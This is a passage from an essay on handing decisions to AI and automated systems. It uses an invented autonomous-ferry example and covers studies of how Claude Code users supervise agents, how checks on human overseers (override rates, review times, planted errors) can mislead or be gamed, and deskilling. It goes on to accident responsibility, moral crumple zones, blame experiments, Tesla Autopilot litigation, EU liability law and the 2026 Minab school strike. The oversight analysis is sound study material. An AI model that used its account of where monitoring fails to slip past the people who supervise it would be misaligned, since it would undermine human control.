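In Utah and California, officials signed a document when the division changed. But in the hypothetical ferry example, a supervisor who starts approving departures at a glance moves the decision from the approval stage to something like the exceptions stage, without any of the evidence that the move requires.

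*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software for them, changes with experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop"), rather than simply losing interest.

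This offers a ferry company only limited reassurance. Most of the work done with the tool isn't safety-critical, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but a ferry crew can't undo a collision. The experienced users also chose to keep using the tool, and they may give it different tasks. Their higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that they catch more of the errors that matter.

Limits can stretch in the same gradual way. Suppose a ferry is full, the reading at the berth is 590 metres, and the shift manager decides 590 is close enough to 600. The ferry arrives safely. A week later 570 seems close enough, and by spring the working limit is 500. Each safe arrival feels like evidence, but 20 of them would show only that the chance of an accident is below about 14%. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger,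 which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but they came to accept the damage because those flights returned safely.

Whole programmes can also expand this way, even when someone approves every step. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that people approve one use of AI in healthcare and soon find they have allowed much more than they envisioned. Utah has since authorised a company to diagnose and treat mild acne with AI. That agreement has its own limits and reviews, so it isn't drift in the way the ferry's 590 metres is. But a good record of renewing prescriptions that doctors wrote would be little evidence that AI can make a diagnosis well.

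### Losing the skill to take the decision back

Every plan to reverse a stage assumes that people can still do the work. A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, raises doubts about that. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

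Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

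The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Critics pointed out that the centres became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI. Tired or hurried doctors miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If doctors had only become worse at working unaided, one would expect the rate with AI to be at least as high as the earlier rate, so the patients or the workload probably changed as well.

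Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the prompts. The remedy depends on which happened, since practice restores a skill but may not restore attention. Either way, the ferry company would be unwise to assume that its supervisors could judge fog next year as well as they do now. It could have them decide one foggy departure in 10 themselves, before they see the ferry's advice. This would give them practice and produce human judgements to compare with the ferry's. Supervisors would still need retesting before they took back the other foggy departures.

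### Warning signs

A company can look for unplanned change in its logs, but every measure has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors override the ferry less often | They have stopped looking | The ferry may have improved, or the fog may have been lighter |
| Reviews get shorter | They approve at a glance | Practice makes people faster. A long review may mean that the supervisor was making coffee |
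| Supervisors miss more planted errors | They no longer catch mistakes | The latest planted errors may be harder |
| The ferries ask for help less often | They have become overconfident | An update may have fixed a common problem |
| Near-miss reports fall | Supervisors are afraid to report, or have got used to near misses | The harbour may be safer |

Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose supervisors refuse 10 of the ferries' first 100 proposals to leave in fog and 4 of the next 100. To find out why, the company could ask a second supervisor to reassess some of the approved departures from the shore instruments alone, without knowing what the ferry proposed or the first supervisor decided. If the second supervisor would have refused several of them, the first has probably become too trusting.

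Review times have a different weakness because people can easily adjust them. If the company requires at least 30 seconds for each approval, supervisors can wait that long and then press the button. The shore radar logs are more informative, though a supervisor can open the radar without looking at it.

*Planted errors* come closest to measuring what the company wants to know. Airports use them in baggage screening, where software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The ferry company could occasionally show a supervisor a false proposal to leave in dangerous fog, with the shore system set to hold the ferry whatever the supervisor answers. The results need careful interpretation because the samples are small. A supervisor who misses two of 20 planted errors has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28%.

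Planting errors also changes what it measures. If 200 foggy departures in a winter include 10 that are really unsafe, 20 planted errors triple the number of times a supervisor should refuse. People look harder for things they find more often, so supervisors will probably catch more real errors while the planting continues. If the company stops planting errors because the result is good, it may lose the alertness that produced the result.

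## Establishing who answers after an accident

Suppose one of the invented ferries hits a kayak in fog and badly injures the kayaker. A supervisor approved the departure, so the supervisor's name will probably come up first. In a fair inquiry, investigators reconstruct who or what made each decision, compare that with the division the company had recorded, and ask whether each person could have acted differently before they consider liability.

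### From the logs to the law

In this example, ferry 7 sent a request to leave when the lowest visibility reading was 720 metres. The supervisor checked the shore radar, judged that the fog wouldn't thicken, and approved the request. The ferry was travelling at 6 metres a second when its radar detected the stationary kayak 300 metres ahead, but for 40 seconds it classified the kayak as a wave. It corrected the classification when the kayak was 60 metres away, then braked and alerted the supervisor. Because the ferry needs 75 metres to stop, it hit the kayak at about 2.7 metres a second, about 14 seconds after the alert.

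The recorded division assigned the departure to the supervisor and obstacle avoidance to the ferry, and each made its assigned decision. But the company had tested version 4.2 of the software, and ferry 7 was running version 4.3, which the supplier had released a week earlier to reduce false alarms from waves. The company's page on obstacle avoidance called for a review after any update, and nobody had done one. Investigators can use a mismatch like this to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove fault, because people sometimes depart from a bad procedure to keep others safe.

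The supervisor could hardly have prevented the collision after the alert, because the median response time in the company's drills is 35 seconds. The supervisor had plenty of time at the berth, but the fog didn't thicken, so refusing would have helped the kayaker only by luck. The operations manager could have delayed the update if the supplier had announced it, and the supplier could have tested it on kayaks in fog.

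Investigators can check part of this by replaying ferry 7's sensor data through version 4.2. If the old version recognises the kayak at 250 metres, the update made the difference. They can't rerun the supervisor's decision, but they can show the same screens to other supervisors who don't know how the crossing ended, since people who do know tend to think the danger was obvious.

The supervisor's approval was still a cause of the collision, since the ferry would otherwise have stayed at its berth. An inquiry that began with liability might have stopped at that approval. But the kayaker faces the costs of the injury at once and can't wait for the whole inquiry, so an insurer can pay before arguing about fault.

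### Evidence that somebody else holds

To reconstruct those 14 seconds, investigators need the software version and settings, the sensor data, and the ferry's classifications with their confidence scores. They also need to know who had control, what commands each side sent, and what the supervisor's screen displayed at each moment. Without a record of the screen, they can't distinguish a supervisor who ignored a warning from one who never saw it. The ferry's clock must also match the shore centre's. If they differ by 10 seconds, the supervisor might seem to have had 4 seconds or 24 instead of 14.

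Companies often keep much less than this. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business systems using an outside AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped a particular result. The organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision may therefore lack the evidence it needs. Piernot is writing about decisions such as hiring and credit, but the ferry company would be in the same position, because it has to answer to the kayaker while the supplier holds the classifier, its test results and the list of changes in version 4.3.

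The company has the most bargaining power before it buys the ferries. It could require the supplier to keep every released version of the software in working order, let independent investigators replay data through it, and hand over the change records after an accident.

### Is anybody responsible?

Some philosophers think that even perfect logs could leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

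1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that changes its own behaviour by learning in use.
3. The machine can't be morally responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

The second premise doesn't fit the ferries, whose software changes only when the supplier releases a new version. It fits better if read as a claim about any learned system, since nobody can list in advance the kayaks that the detector will miss. But then the first premise looks too strong, because the owner of a dog that has bitten people can't predict whom it will bite next but knows enough to keep it on a lead. Porter makes this kind of reply in arguing that responsibility traces back to those who delegated the task.

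Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might do something they hadn't intended, and the commanding officer who sent it out didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for such deaths. Because nobody can in this case, he concludes that using the weapon would be unethical.

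Sparrow argues that holding the officer responsible is unfair if the weapon's choices are really its own, even if the officer knowingly took the risk, as officers do when ordering artillery fire that may miss. His argument therefore gets stronger as weapons become more independent, but it helps little with a system that recommends targets to people.

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is any responsibility gap. He holds that responsibility has several forms, including having an action reflect on one's character, owing others an explanation, and being open to sanctions. He argues that people who see a gap look for one strict form and, when they don't find it, conclude that there is no responsibility at all. But people can still demand reasons from the designers, impose penalties and insist on changes to the machine. On this view, holding someone responsible is a practice that people can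 adapt to new technology.

The kayaker might accept all of this and still want to know whether anybody did wrong. If the supplier tested carefully and the detector missed a kind of kayak that nobody had thought of, those involved will have good reasons for what they did, and nobody will be to blame. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "responsibility" means. Role and legal responsibility can be assigned in advance, and causal responsibility can be investigated. At most, the gap concerns moral responsibility, and in that respect the case may be no different from an accident with a conventional machine in which nobody was at fault.

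### The nearest person

Too much blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that designers, managers and regulators share control of a complex system with its operators, but that accounts of an accident concentrate on the operators, who were closest to it. The operators then take more blame than their control justifies, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. A *moral crumple zone* can form without anybody intending it. Ryan and colleagues' term "liability sink" describes much the same danger.

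One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and let water escape. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

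The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but they had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, and the tank from which they inferred it stayed full. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Even the presidential commission, which identified systemic problems, wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people hadn't failed.

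Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, much of the criticism went to Boeing. Judging that blame is misplaced also requires some idea of where it belongs, which takes an inquiry like the one into ferry 7. But her argument can hold even if there is a responsibility gap, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, the person nearest the accident is easy to blame.

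### Experiments on blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controls the car, and a second driver watches and can intervene. The second driver either wrongly swerves off a safe course or fails to correct the first driver's mistake, depending on the version.

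When only the second driver erred, humans and machines received similar blame, with average ratings of 53.4 and 49.8, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When both drivers erred, humans received more blame than machines, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. The machine also received less blame in that case than it did for the same mistake with no human involved.

| Study | Who drives | Who watches | Rating for the machine driver |
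|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | Machine | 68.0 |
| 1 | Machine | Human | 57.2 |
| 2 | Machine | Nobody | 75.6 |
| 2 | Machine | Human | 59.5 |
| 2 | Human | Machine | 48.5 |

These ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's ratings include those of its manufacturer. Participants considered the human and the machine about equally competent, so a low opinion of machines doesn't explain the difference. In a third study, however, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the gap shrank to about two points and was no longer statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

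Participants read short stories and heard no evidence about how hard it is to monitor a machine. Niek Beckers and colleagues examined that difficulty in 2022, in an experiment that was not an exact replication. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This finding is a good reason for investigators to ask formally what each person could have done, and to record the answer before they discuss blame.

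Awad and colleagues conclude that if jurors think like the study's participants, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faults in cars that people supervise, and legislators may have to set the rules instead.

### Legal answers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of this question in advance. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as running a red light. That immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The person also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The authorities can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Under an earlier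 law, the insurer compensates victims first, then recovers the money from whoever is liable. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The Act should protect the occupants of authorised cars from being blamed for accidents they had little control over. It gives much less protection to a driver who has to supervise a system such as Tesla's Autopilot, since a car that needs supervision doesn't count as self-driving. That driver keeps all the usual responsibilities of driving and must also monitor the system, which people do badly. The Act does forbid companies from marketing such a system in ways likely to mislead people about what it can do.

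*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of a jury deciding who was responsible after an accident. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

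Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025, a federal jury found the company 33% responsible, according to CBT News, which left 67% for McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, 82% of Tesla's $243 million total, so the percentages of fault are a poor guide to who pays.

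The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the manufacturer, which fits the experiments on blame. This is weak evidence for them, though, because the driver was clearly wrong to look for his phone at 62 miles an hour. The large punitive award also suggests that jurors can be severe with a manufacturer. They may have objected to how Tesla presented Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later found to be staged, in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That wording comes close to presenting the driver as a moral crumple zone.

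The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief asking the appeals court to reverse the judgment. The appeal was pending in August, so the 33% could still change.

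The Washington Post reported after the trial that Tesla had said it couldn't find important crash data, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. Most injured people couldn't count on finding an expert who could do this.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help people injured by AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that is too technically complex for the claimant to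 prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive also treats shared fault differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and may then seek a contribution from that person. On the jury's figures, a company in Tesla's position would owe the whole $129 million and could try to recover about $86 million from the driver, who probably couldn't pay it. Victims would be better protected, although European courts seldom award punitive damages.

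If ferry 7 reached the market after that date, the kayaker could use these rules against the supplier of version 4.3. The rules wouldn't cover the ferry company's failure to review the update. That would be a question of negligence under national law, and would depend heavily on the company's written records.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there has been no final count.

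The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school, and The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation had also found the United States responsible. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November.

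US officials also confirmed that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the wider campaign, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the use of Maven in the campaign doesn't establish that it selected the school, or that a software fault caused the mistake.

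Officials told The New York Times that ordinary human error, rather than new technology, probably caused the strike on the Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who think the site was on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the analysts either missed public information about it or failed to add it to the database. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. On this account, more automation might have helped, since software can compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anybody asked for such a check.

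According to a later report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these alerts for "expediency". O'Connor summarises other press accounts that blame over-reliance on AI. These explanations describe opposite errors, because people who ignore a machine's warning are relying on it too little. Both could be true if commanders trusted the system's list of targets but disregarded its alerts.

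The companies involved accept no fault. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in September. Maven also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. If a developer doesn't know how its customer used its model, it can't explain the decision either.

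In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The finding about the point of impact is compatible with the accounts of outdated intelligence, since the military could have aimed at the building believing it was part of the base.

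If a person made the final decision, as Amodei said, then the weapon did not choose and attack the school by itself, and someone had the authority to refuse. We still wouldn't know what that person knew, how long they had, or whether refusing was a realistic option. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

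A shortage of time for review can result from somebody's decision. Albergotti reports that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If a proper check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working at any one time for 24 hours. The half hour is a guess, but the estimate suggests that commanders could have made time for proper checks by assigning more reviewers or attacking fewer targets on the first day.

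Who deserves blame depends on who saw the alerts. If senior commanders saw them and went ahead, they had the authority, the information and probably the time to act differently, and blaming AI would excuse them. If a junior reviewer saw only an entry on a list, with no sign of how old the intelligence was, that reviewer would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The reports support the first version, but they rely on anonymous sources.

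The organisation under investigation also controls the evidence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had let investigators interview only a handful of officers, and members of Congress had not seen the findings. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the intelligence review and had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

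If the targeting platform displayed alerts and commanders bypassed them, its records may well show when that happened and under whose account. Some details may be lost. President Trump went further, saying he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.
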